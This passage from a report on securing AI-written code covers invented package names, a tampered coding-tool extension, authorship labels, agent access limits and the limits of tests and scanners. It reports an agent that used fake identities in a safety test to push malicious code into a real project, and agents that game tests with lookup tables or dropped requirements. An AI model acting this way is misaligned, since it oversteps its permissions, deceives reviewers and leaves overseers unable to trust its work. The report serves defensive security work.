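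Two years earlier, Spracklen and colleagues had found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Open models seem to have caught up, judging by DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model Churilov tested, which had a rate of 4.8%. The best commercial models have barely improved since GPT-4 Turbo, which had a rate of 3.6% in the older study.

Small models that people run on their own computers may do worse. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found rates of invented names of 0 to 10% on routine coding requests, but 40 to 73% on prompts designed to elicit them. The higher range shows how often hostile or confusing requests can make these models invent names, and should not be used to estimate the rate in daily work.

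Invented package names are hard to count. Earlier versions of Churilov's study gave rates about a quarter higher, partly because a Python package can have one name in the registry and another in the code that uses it, so some correct code was counted as invented. The revised study checked each name against the live registries in two rounds, at least 12 hours apart.

An invented package name is harmless until somebody registers it. Of 2,282 names the models invented, 25 (1.1%) appeared in a registry within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders, who also reserve such names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

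If about 3% of answers contain an invented name and strangers register about 1% of those names within six months, around three answers in 10,000 point to a package that a stranger has since registered. Most of those packages may not be malicious. This rough estimate treats all names alike, but an attacker would prefer the ones that models invent most often. All five models invented the same 104 names, so a single registration could reach users of several companies' models.

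Churilov's list of shared names was public by mistake from April 2026 until November, which allowed a test of whether attackers were watching for such names. Strangers registered one of the 104 published names, about the same rate as for names that had stayed private. That is mildly reassuring, but the comparison was too small to detect an increase in registrations of less than roughly tenfold.

Checking that a package exists works only until an attacker registers the name. Half of the suspicious names flagged by Raj and Sahu's detector already belonged to registered packages, typically poor imitations of well-known projects. A reader can easily miss the difference, since 54 of the 104 shared names are one character away from a real package's name. Checking against a list of packages the company has already approved is safer, because a newly registered name won't be on it. An agent that can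 search the registry may also correct some of the package names it invents, though Churilov's test couldn't measure this because the models worked alone.

### Compromised coding tools

Developers can choose a real package from a reputable company and still receive an attacker's version. On 29 October 2026, the extension marketplace of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, served a tampered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This lasted about 11 hours, and Cursor's *Security notice* says it affected at most 5,000 users.

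The tampered extension tried to install a backdoor that would let the attacker log in to the developer's computer. On most machines a key step failed, because the malicious code contained errors and lacked administrator rights. It could still send details of the machine to the attacker and leave parts of itself behind after the user uninstalled the extension. Cursor therefore told affected users to clean their machines and replace any passwords and keys the attacker might have reached.

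Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reports that the attacker got in through Fireworks AI, a supplier that ran AI models for Cursor and exposed an access key Cursor had issued to it. The key gave only read access to a shared storage area, but some of the files there contained further credentials. The attacker used these to reach Cursor's internal services and eventually replaced the stored copies of the extension that the marketplace distributed.

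Anthropic's own release of the extension and Microsoft's marketplace were unaffected. Even a perfect review of Anthropic's code would not have protected these users, because the attacker changed the copy after Anthropic had released it. With Thompson's compiler and the xz Utils release package, people also checked one thing and ran another. The missing check was a comparison between the copy Cursor served and the one Anthropic had published. Keeping credentials out of storage that a supplier could read would also have stopped this attack earlier.

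This incident is relevant to AI-written code because a coding tool runs on the developer's computer with the developer's access. An attacker who controls that computer can submit changes under the developer's name, and a reviewer would see a familiar author. No model misbehaved, and Cursor hasn't reported that the attacker altered any customer's software.

### A model's own conduct

Finally, a model might plant a defect without any attacker telling it to. The closest public case came from a safety test that reached a real project. AISI ran agents on a cyber security challenge 122 times, using several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

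In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project unrelated to the test and created fake online identities to help win approval. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent had wrongly concluded the project would give it a way into the simulated company network it was supposed to attack. It spent 34 hours on the attempt. A bystander who read the proposed change warned publicly that it was malicious, and the project's maintainer closed the pull request.

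The test conditions were very different from those of an ordinary coding job. Mythos 5 is a restricted model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work, and The Hacker News notes that both models ran with their providers' cyber misuse filters switched off. AISI also deliberately gave the agents open internet access. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* adds that AISI saw only a few events and believes they caused no real-world harm.

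The 17-to-two split also doesn't establish that one model is more dangerous than the other. Most of the actions came from a few related chains of behaviour, largely by one agent, and AISI doesn't show in its report that it tested the two models under matching conditions.

AISI had told the agent to break into a simulated network, so the attempt isn't evidence of a hidden goal to sabotage software. The agent was pursuing its assigned goal and picked a target that nobody had approved. That is still a problem for companies that use agents, because an agent with an innocent goal could also weaken a check if that seemed the quickest way to finish. AISI's test lacked a limit on whom the agent could contact, but the human review that the agent was trying to get past worked.

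### How likely are planted defects?

Sceptics can fairly object that, as of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported a widely deployed model planting a backdoor of its own accord. The Mythos 5 case is not a counterexample, because the model was restricted, its safeguards were off and the attempt failed. Models now write a large share of new code at some companies, so if they often planted backdoors, somebody should have noticed by now. A security researcher who caught a model sabotaging its users would also have good reason to publish.

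The usual reply is that an absence of reports is weak evidence when detection is poor. Somebody has to find the defect, recognise that it was deliberate and trace it to the model before a report can appear. Freund found the xz Utils backdoor by accident, and the missing login checks in CrowdStrike's experiment looked like ordinary carelessness.

The strength of the evidence from a lack of public reports depends on the number of planted defects. Suppose each defect has a 5% chance of leading to a public report, independently of the others. With 10 defects, the chance of no reports is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With 100, it falls to about 0.6%. A lack of reports is therefore quite good evidence against hundreds of such defects but weak evidence against a handful. The 5% figure is invented, and defects from a single model would not be independent. They might resemble each other, so that finding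 one would lead to finding the rest, or they might all go undetected because they exploit the same blind spot.

Tests before release could provide better evidence, but their results can also be disputed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, and that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. If they recognised the test, their good behaviour is much weaker evidence of what they would do in a company's codebase.

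Reports are a better guide to the other routes because attackers have already used some of them. Attackers have registered an invented package name with malware and tampered with a coding tool that up to 5,000 people may have downloaded. A company with a limited budget should deal with packages and tools first. Checking them against an approved list and the publisher's copy costs little, and it works whether or not anyone ever proves that a model would sabotage its users. Sabotage by the model itself is harder to rule out, and the case for guarding against it depends more on the damage a single planted defect could do than on how often anyone has seen one.

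## Recording authorship and limiting what an agent can do

If a coding agent sabotages one change, or a model repeatedly makes the same honest mistake, the company has to review everything else that agent or model worked on, so it needs to know which changes those were. A gate therefore starts by establishing what produced a change. The evidence ranges from a line of text that anyone can delete to a digital signature that is very hard to forge. Even a signature shows only where code came from, so signed code can still have flaws such as a missing ownership check.

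### Labels

Git, the program most teams use to track changes, stores a message with every commit. The author can end the message with a line such as "Assisted-by" or "Co-Authored-By" followed by the name of an AI tool. Claude Code and some other agents now add such a line by default (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*).

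The line is ordinary text, so a developer can delete it before submitting the change or add it to work done without a model. Even the author's name in a commit comes from a setting on the developer's machine. A label therefore shows only that somebody added the line or left it in place, and its absence is almost no evidence that a person wrote the code.

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has tried labeling AI-assisted code on a large scale. Its rules go back to a 2025 meeting where maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to accept, agreed that a human must answer for every patch, or proposed change, and that contributors should disclose their tools (It's FOSS, *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, 2026). Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* also forbids agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, which a person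 uses to certify their right to submit the code. Patches made with AI help were supposed to carry an "Assisted-by" line.

About 10% of the 18,533 commits in a late test version of Linux 7.3 had that line, although kernel developers believe AI use is much more common. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that many contributors don't know about the requirement and others ignore it on purpose. Nobody can calculate the omission rate without knowing how many commits involved AI. If 40% did, three quarters of the labels would be missing. Any study that identifies AI-written code by its labels also misses an unknown share of it.

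### What open-source projects require

The kernel's developers disagree about what the label is for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, defended it in a July 2026 mailing-list thread called *remove the requirement for LLM attribution*. He wanted to know when someone had used a model so that he could review the patch accordingly. Another participant used the information to decide how to review and prioritize a patch. David Hildenbrand (2026) replied that he couldn't rule out AI use when the label was missing, and that the label didn't explain how the author had used AI. It would be the same whether an agent wrote a whole driver or a model tidied one comment.

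The label had also become less informative. It originally named the model, but Christian Brauner's (2026) patch *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* reduced it to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner argued that naming models gave proprietary software companies free advertising and added little useful information. The name may add little for a reviewer, but without it, someone who later discovers that one model keeps making the same mistake can no longer search for that model's work.

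By October, Kroah-Hartman supported a proposal by Sasha Levin, another kernel developer, to drop the requirement. Laurent Pinchart objected that the project needs clear expectations even if some people ignore them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued that developers have to understand their code, whatever tools they use, and sarcastically suggested banning compilers too. Kernel maintainers had not yet merged the change in mid-October, Linuxiac reports.

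Maintainers would still expect authors to explain how they made a patch, but in the cover letter, the message that accompanies a set of patches, rather than in the permanent record of changes. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post that quotes this plan, objects that nobody will then be able to tell easily whether a model introduced a defect. The objection is fair, since a cover letter mainly helps the person reviewing the patch at the time. Still, the mailing-list archives keep those letters, and the label was missing from too many commits to support a reliable investigation.

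Debian, a volunteer project that assembles a complete operating system around the kernel, put the question to a vote in August 2026, with eight proposals that included a ban on contributions made with AI (*General Resolution*, 2026). Supporters of the ban argued that the copyright status of AI output is unclear, that models mix packaging conventions from different decades, and that newcomers who depend on AI burden reviewers without learning enough to become reviewers themselves. They also objected to AI companies overloading public websites to collect training data. They admitted that the ban could be hard to enforce and would rely on contributors' good faith.

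Debian's winning proposal neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. It argues that responsible use leaves volunteers more time for work that needs judgment, and that the same standards should apply to every contribution. Contributors must understand, review and test what they submit, and remain responsible for it. Debian encourages them to disclose AI use but doesn't require it.

Debian's *vote 002 results* (2026) lists 425 votes. The ban would have changed Debian's founding principles, so it needed three times as many votes for it as against. It got 144 for and 257 against, so it would have failed under a simple majority too. A milder proposal would have kept AI output out of Debian while letting people use AI for research and analysis. Voters preferred it to making no decision by 213 to 192, but preferred the winner to it by 251 to 139. The winner also beat a proposal that contributors should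 disclose substantial AI help, by 203 to 148.

Gentoo, another volunteer-run version of Linux, does ban AI contributions. Its council adopted the rule in April 2024 over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics, and the failed Debian proposal drew on Gentoo's text. The ban covers work done for Gentoo itself, but not outside software whose developers used AI.

Gentoo can't detect AI-written code any more reliably than Debian can. A ban probably reduces AI contributions, because most volunteers follow the rules of a project they care about. But it also gives anyone who breaks the rule a reason to hide it. A project that wants to refuse AI-written code may accept that drawback, but one that wants to review such code differently needs authors to feel safe admitting that they used AI.

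### What labels do to reviewers

Kroah-Hartman's original argument assumed that reviewers can use a label. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tested how a label changes reviewers' behaviour by tracking the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Some passages had a header with the name of a fictional AI tool, a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, but people had written all the code before ChatGPT existed. Each passage had the header for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code couldn't explain the results.

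Participants looked longer at labelled code when it was complex. They spent about 15 extra seconds (60% longer) on one 25-line passage and 5 extra seconds (a third longer) on a complicated six-line one. The label made no meaningful difference for very short code.

The researchers measured thoroughness by how far the eye jumps between resting points, because shorter jumps suggest line-by-line reading rather than skimming. The label didn't change that distance, although many participants believed they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. But jump length is a narrow measure of care. An earlier study that Khojah and colleagues cite found that people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, so the extra time may have been useful. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't measure whether anyone found them.

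The header also highlighted the passage and supplied a prompt, so AI authorship may not explain all the extra attention. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt, and seven of them used it to check the code against what the author had asked for. The prompt is worth keeping with the change because it could help a reviewer notice a misunderstood request.

Butler and colleagues asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code and rate both the code and its author. The researchers randomly assigned each author a junior or very senior title and a commit message stating whether the author had used AI. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on any rating. An earlier study at a Chinese technology company found that reviewers rated engineers who used AI 9% less competent, but that penalty came from reviewers who didn't use AI themselves. Almost 98% of the Microsoft participants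 used AI to write code.

Some participants may have missed the disclosure, which was one sentence in the commit message. Butler and colleagues didn't check who noticed it, although participants mentioned AI in 28 of 238 written remarks about labelled code and only 7 of 236 about unlabelled code. The disclosure also described AI as helping a human author, so the result may not apply to a pull request from an autonomous agent.

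Participants rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it seemed to come from a junior engineer. The study didn't test agents that work under a person's name, but the result suggests that reviewers may rate an agent's code more highly if it is submitted through a senior engineer's account.

People may also use an authorship label to choose between changes. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese et al., 2026), 93 participants, mostly students, chose the better of two fixes for each of four real vulnerabilities. The researchers then falsely told them that a person had written one fix and an AI model the other, and let them change their choices. AI models had written every fix, and the researchers had checked that all of them worked.

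Participants dropped their original choice 17% of the time when told it came from AI and 6% when told it came from a person. The students accounted for the whole difference. The 14 professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under each condition, which is far too little data to show that professionals are unaffected by the label. The students who switched to the fix labeled as human-written were abandoning the one they had judged better on its merits.

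None of the three experiments measured whether a label helps reviewers find flaws. Until somebody tests that, the better reasons to label code are to trace it later and to decide automatically which checks it must pass. Both uses require labels that don't depend on the author's memory or honesty.

### Separate accounts for agents

Companies can get more reliable authorship records than volunteer projects because they control their employees' machines and logins. If an agent works through a developer's account, the logs show only the developer. If it has its own account, the code host records the agent's name on every pull request, and the agent can't remove that record as it could a line in a commit message. The company can also give the agent fewer permissions than the developer has, or disable its account without locking anyone out.

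The record should identify the person who requested the work and the particular run of the agent. Without the requester's name, a developer could have an agent write a change and then approve it as if they were an independent reviewer. Identifying the run matters because a company with hundreds of agents on one account couldn't otherwise tell which of them had read a malicious ticket.

An account shows whose credentials were used to submit the code, but someone else may have written it. A developer can still copy code from an AI chat window and submit it under their own account, and anyone using stolen credentials looks like the account's owner.

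### Signed build records

Accounts cover a change up to the merge, but production runs the package built afterwards. To connect the two, a build service can use a secret key to sign a record of what it built. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the record since.

In-toto, an open standard, provides a common format for such records, which it calls attestations. Each attestation identifies a file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if they do. It also contains a claim about the file and the claim's type. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a security framework, specifies what a claim about a build should contain and how well the build service must protect it.

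For the invoice change, the build service fetches the merged code, builds the package and calculates its hash. It then signs a statement recording the hash, the codebase and version it built the package from, and the settings it used. Before deployment, another program recalculates the package's hash, checks the signature and confirms that the codebase and build service are the ones the company expects. If anything doesn't match, production rejects the package. This is one way to provide the proof that Spradlin and colleagues want production systems to require.

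SLSA has three main levels for builds. At level 1, a record of the build exists but is easy to forge. At level 2, a hosted build service signs the record. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the code being built. Level 3 is particularly relevant to coding agents because the scripts and tests they write may run during the build. If that code could read the key, a manipulated agent could sign a false record.

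Such a check would stop an engineer from deploying a package built on a personal laptop. The same kind of comparison would have exposed the tampered Claude Code extension. But a build record would not catch the missing ownership check, since the service would build the flawed code and sign an accurate record of it. The person behind the xz Utils backdoor signed the compromised releases with a genuine key, and the signatures were valid because that person was authorised to publish.

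A build record starts with the merged code, so it doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote it. A newer part of SLSA covers how changes enter a codebase, and its highest level requires review by a second person. In-toto lets organisations define their own types of claim, so a company could have the platform that runs its agents sign a record of the model version, the prompt and everything the agent read. After an attack, investigators could use that record to find a malicious sentence planted in a support ticket. The platform should write the record because a manipulated or hostile agent could leave that sentence out. The record is worth keeping for the company's own investigations, even if the law doesn't require it.

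### Limiting what the agent can reach

Records help a company trace harm, but they don't stop an agent from causing it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat advanced models like powerful insiders who might make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026) reports that he also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task.

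Microsoft sells both AI agents and security software, so the argument suits its business. It is still a sensible starting point, because limits on access work even when nobody knows whether the agent is careless, manipulated or hostile. The comparison with an employee understates the danger that a thousand copies of a model can share a weakness and act on it within minutes. But a company can also restrict an agent in ways few employees would accept, such as recording every command and wiping its computer after each task.

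The invoice agent works in a temporary environment, isolated from other systems, with a copy of the code and some made-up invoices. It can reach only the internet addresses that the company has approved. If it installs a malicious package, the package finds no customer data and can't send what it does find to an unapproved address. The AISI test in which Mythos 5 reached a real project had no such limit on internet access. An agent without open internet access can't look up unfamiliar documentation, but the company can reduce this problem by keeping its own copies of common manuals and approved packages.

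**Short-lived credentials.** The agent needs a credential to fetch the code and submit its pull request. A separate service can issue one that expires after an hour and works for only one codebase, whereas a thief could use a permanent key for months. An attacker could still act within the hour, so the permissions have to be narrow as well. Permissions that look narrow can turn out to be broader, as with the read-only key in the Cursor breach.

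**The agent should have no direct write access to production.** It can propose the wider storage permission by editing a settings file in its pull request. After approval, a deployment service applies the setting using credentials that the agent never sees. The agent can also write a script to fill in the database column and test it on a copy of the database. The company must also make sure the agent can't merge its own pull request, because if every merge goes live automatically, an agent that can merge can change production.

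An agent shouldn't be able to change the checks its code must pass. An agent told to make all the tests pass can fix the code or delete the failing tests. The instructions for running the checks should come from the approved version of the codebase, so that a pull request can't change how it is checked. The agent's account shouldn't be able to turn off required reviews or change the scanner's settings.

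Tests are harder to protect because a good agent should add tests for its new code and sometimes has to update old ones. Banning it from editing them would make it less useful. The company can instead run the approved versions of existing tests alongside the agent's versions, and require a person to approve any test that the agent removes or loosens. Because tests execute the agent's code, the machine that runs them should hold no production passwords or signing keys.

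Nadella's requirement that someone can stop a model mid-task also depends on these limits. A message telling the agent to stop works only if the agent cooperates, whereas cancelling its credentials and shutting down its workspace doesn't require its cooperation. This is safe while the agent is writing a draft, because nobody relies on the draft yet. If the agent were halfway through rewriting the live invoice table, stopping it could leave some customers' records updated and others not.

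## What automated checks can establish

Each automated check on a pull request compares the change with something people have written down, such as the rules of a programming language, an expected result or a list of known flaws. The invoice endpoint can pass nearly all of these checks because nobody wrote down that an invoice belongs to one customer.

### Compilation and types

Compilation usually comes first because it is quick. The compiler rejects source code that breaks the language's grammar and, in many languages, code that mixes up types of data, such as numbers and dates. Code that compiles may still do the wrong thing. For example, the invoice endpoint compiles because it takes an invoice number and returns an invoice, and those types are the same whoever makes the request.

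Programmers can also use types to prevent some omissions. If the only function that fetches an invoice requires the customer's account as well as the invoice number, code that leaves out the account won't compile. An agent could still supply the wrong account.

Passing one check is a poor predictor of passing another. In *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), 90% to 92% of the C++ programs written by three open models compiled, against 98.2% of those written by people. The AI programs also set off run-time error detectors 3.6 times as often. But clang-tidy, a static analysis tool, flagged 59.2% of the human programs and at most 33.6% of the AI ones. A firm that relied on clang-tidy alone would have concluded that the AI code was safer.

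### Tests

A passing test shows that the code gave the expected results on the chosen inputs, but it could still fail on others. For example, an endpoint that lets customers download each other's invoices will pass a test that logs in as one customer and downloads that customer's own invoice. To catch the flaw, the test needs to log in as a second customer, request the first customer's invoice, and check that the request is refused. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (2026), which classifies more than 100 flaws of this kind reported by outside researchers, recommends setting up two accounts before testing because a single account can't confirm the problem.

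Several studies have measured how often AI-written code passes its tests but is still unacceptable. In an experiment published in March 2026, four maintainers of the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the automated tests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected about half of those that passed, even after adjusting for their strictness. (They also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the same projects had merged.) Some rejections were about style, but others were for changes that broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

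The experiment shows that the tests measured only part of what the maintainers wanted. It doesn't show that today's agents would fail half the time, because the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents, unlike human contributors, had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments.

The tests are often weak. The maintainers' experiment used tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real reported problems and the projects' own tests grade the results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier effort to add tests to SWE-bench, which exposed 345 patches that the original tests had wrongly passed. For *Arctic-SWE* (2026), an automated judge wrote plausible but wrong patches, as well as correct ones that differed from the official solution, and ran both kinds against the test suites of coding tasks. It rejected 30.0% of the suites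 for accepting a wrong patch and 17.6% for refusing a correct one. The 30.0% figure is a minimum, because the judge may have missed wrong patches that would have passed. The 17.6% figure fits a warning from OpenAI that project tests written to check one specific change can be too strict.

An agent can also pass the tests without doing the task. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, mentions an agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data, and still passed its tests.

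*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem on 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Agents received written requirements and visible tests that each covered one feature. Hidden tests then combined those features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test did both in the same query. The requirements covered everything in the hidden tests, so a correct solution would pass both sets.

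Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones, where Claude Code's scores were 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The worst drop grew with the size of the task, from 21 points when the reference solution had under 10,000 lines to 100 points when it had over 25,000. In one case, an agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line lookup table keyed to the test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a measure without achieving the goal it is meant to measure. The lookup table clearly fits that definition. But an agent that honestly tried to build a database and produced features that don't work together would show the same kind of gap. The figures are better evidence that visible tests overstate quality than that agents cheat.

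### When one model writes the code and the tests

Coding agents usually write the tests for their own code, so the tests can repeat the agent's misunderstanding, as with the agent that gave every employee of a client firm the download button.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much a model's own faulty code affects its tests. They had five models solve programming problems, kept solutions that gave wrong answers, and asked the model that wrote each one for tests. Tests written after the faulty code caught 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written first, from the task description alone. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't remove the difference.

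The absolute rates are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues discarded programs that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, then kept the most subtle fault for each task. The comparison between 14% and 25% is more informative because it suggests that a model treats its existing code as evidence of what the code should do. Writing the tests first removes that influence, but a model that misreads the request can still make the same mistake in both the tests and the code.

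Agents also use tests to decide when they have finished, and this signal is unreliable too. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), when an agent passed a test of its own choosing, its patch failed the hidden tests in 25% to 34% of runs. Choosing better tests helped somewhat. For one model, 72% of patches were correct when the agent had run the file or module containing the tests that would later grade it, compared with 60% when it had run only its own script. Telling an agent to keep going wouldn't have fixed much, since only 2% to 6% of the runs that passed the agent's chosen test with an incorrect patch later reached a correct one.

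*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that an agent's own tests make it harder to distinguish the checks it uses while working from an independent final assessment. A team can keep the two separate by storing some tests where the agent can't read them. It can also ask the person who requested the feature to list, in plain words, who should and shouldn't be able to download an invoice. That list takes a few minutes to write and is the only part of the process that doesn't depend on how the model interprets the request.

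### Static analysis

A static analysis tool, or scanner, compares source code against a set of rules, and a pass means that no rule matched. It works best for finding dangerous code that is present, such as a database command built from a customer's text. *SPLASH* (2026) notes that a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match.

Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, explain the difference with an invoice endpoint almost identical to the one in the running example. SQL injection is the same mistake in every program, so someone can write a rule for it once. But an endpoint that returns any invoice to any logged-in user would be correct in an application where everyone shares the invoices. Nothing in the line that fetches the invoice shows which kind of application it is. The scanner would also have to establish that no other part of the program restricts access. CodeQL,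 which follows data through a program, and Semgrep, which mainly matches patterns, found none of the 30 real access-control flaws in Duarte and colleagues' test. (Their own method, which has an AI model infer each application's rules, found 19.)

Scanners can also miss flaws that are visible in the code. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested scanners on 90 flaws in AI-written code that a mathematical solver had confirmed. Pattern-matching scanners caught two, both because the code also contained a different function that Semgrep warns about, and CodeQL caught none. The collection contains only the kinds of flaws that the solver can find, which puts other tools at a disadvantage. In a more favorable test, *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) used CodeQL rules that people had checked and corrected for the benchmark. CodeQL's results differed from a manual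 inspection on only 3 of 40 samples.

Scanner findings are also useful feedback for the agent. When Surikov gave each model the scanners' findings and an AI reviewer's comments and asked it to repair its code, the number of findings fell by 29% to 69%, depending on the model. However, 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced a new kind of finding, so the scan has to run again after each repair. The same scanners graded the repaired code, so these figures leave out any flaws the scanners can't detect.

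### How many alarms are real

A scanner's value depends on its catch rate, its false-alarm rate and how common flaws are. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 changes, 40 are flawed. A scanner that catches 75% of the flawed changes and wrongly flags 5% of the 960 clean ones would raise 30 true alarms and 48 false ones, and would miss 10 flawed changes.

Most of the alarms are false, even though the scanner wrongly flags only one clean change in 20, because clean changes are so much more common than flawed ones. The scan is still worth running, because it reduces the share of flawed changes from 4% of all changes to about 1.1% of the 922 that pass. People have to examine 78 changes to get that improvement.

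Real scanners do worse than this invented one in the two studies that allow a comparison. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, had reviewers check 1,080 pieces of code from GPT-4o by hand, each written for a task designed to invite one type of flaw. The reviewers found that flaw in 39% of them. CodeQL caught 34% of the flawed samples, and 67% of its alarms were correct. Semgrep caught 54%, but only 52% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that CodeQL wrongly flagged about 11% of the clean samples and Semgrep about 31%. (They also imply that CodeQL was right about 68% of all samples, whereas the paper gives 61%, so the rates are approximate.)

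*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) tested CodeQL and Semgrep on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects, half taken before a security fix and half after. The 2026 version of CodeQL flagged 20.7% of the vulnerable snapshots and 21.3% of the fixed ones. Semgrep flagged 46.5% and 47.9%, respectively. By this measure, an alarm gave no information about whether the vulnerability was present.

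The table applies each pair of rates to the same 1,000 changes.

| Scanner and test set | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Caught, of 40 flawed | False alarms, of 960 clean | Flawed share of changes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scanner | 75% | 5% | 30 | 48 | 1.1% |
| CodeQL, AI-written samples | 34% | 11% | 14 | 106 | 3.0% |
| Semgrep, AI-written samples | 54% | 31% | 22 | 298 | 2.7% |
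| CodeQL, C and C++ projects | 20.7% | 21.3% | 8 | 204 | 4.0% |
| Semgrep, C and C++ projects | 46.5% | 47.9% | 19 | 460 | 4.1% |

The last two rows come from a harsher test than everyday use. Tang and colleagues counted any warning in the files that the fix changed, even unrelated ones, and most unrelated warnings remain after the fix. In one snapshot of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, CodeQL warned about the same line before and after the fix, which changed something else. Many teams avoid this problem by showing reviewers only the warnings that a change adds. The first two measured rows may also exaggerate the false alarms, because even the clean samples came from tasks in which a flaw is easy to introduce, unlike most everyday changes.

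Tang and colleagues also found that every Semgrep run reported success, even though in 79% of cases the logs recorded that the tool had run out of time or failed to read some of the code. A gate should therefore treat a partial scan as a failure, or at least report it.

A team can reduce false alarms by adjusting the rules. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) reviewed 500 false alarms from CodeQL's ten noisiest Java rules and found recurring causes. Its revised rules removed 81.8% of the false alarms. Requiring two scanners to agree also reduces false alarms, but it misses many flaws. In Firouzi and Ghafari's sample, 76% of the alarms that both tools raised were correct, but those alarms caught only 30% of the flaws.

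Buyers will struggle to find such numbers for most products. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveyed the research on 246 security scanners and found only nine papers that reported a false-positive rate. More often, a paper shows only that a tool can find some vulnerabilities. A firm can measure its own rates by running the scanner on a few hundred past changes whose flaws it already knows.

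### Secrets, dependencies and policy rules

A secret scanner searches a change for text that looks like a password or an access key. A pass means no text matched a known format, so a password that looks like an ordinary word can go undetected. A dependency scanner compares the packages a program uses with public lists of known vulnerabilities. A pass means nobody had reported a flaw in those versions by the time of the scan. The backdoored releases of XZ Utils would have passed for about five weeks. Teams therefore repeat dependency scans on code that hasn't changed.

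Neither scan can detect the missing ownership check, since the invoice change contains no password and adds no package.

Policy rules are requirements that a company writes in a form a program can enforce. The program checks the proposed code or configuration, and a pass means that the change breaks none of the written rules. One rule might forbid any setting that opens storage to the internet, and another might block any change to who can read invoices until a named person approves it. The second rule would block the invoice change because it widens a storage permission, but the person reviewing it might not notice the missing ownership check in a different file.

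*Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes how an agent's patch can follow the request and pass the tests but still break a rule that everyone in the business assumes. If an expert explains the problem only in conversation, the next agent can make the same mistake. The paper recommends saving the rejected patch as a test, together with the reason it was wrong. The invoice team could do this the first time somebody notices a missing ownership check, and then require a test for every endpoint that returns customer records, to check that one customer can't see another's. This helps agents more than people, because people tend to remember such a mistake, while an agent may start each task with no memory of the last one.

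### Fuzzing

Fuzzing runs a program on random or deliberately odd inputs and watches for crashes. It needs no expected results, so it can try millions of inputs that no programmer would think of. A pass means nothing crashed in the time available. Fuzzing is good at finding memory errors but poor at finding wrong answers, because wrong answers don't usually cause a crash.

A fuzzer pointed at the invoice endpoint might request thousands of invoice numbers and receive thousands of strangers' bills, and each response would look like a success. *AuthProbe* (2026) notes that tools that generate inputs for web services have no model of ownership, so they find server errors rather than leaks between users. Its own method first uses the service to find out which records each test account owns. It can then request those records using another account, and a successful response shows that access control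 has failed.

Code can still contain bugs after years of fuzzing. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports on 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing widely used software. While trying to prove that this code had no bugs, Claude found some that had escaped detection for years.

### Formal proof

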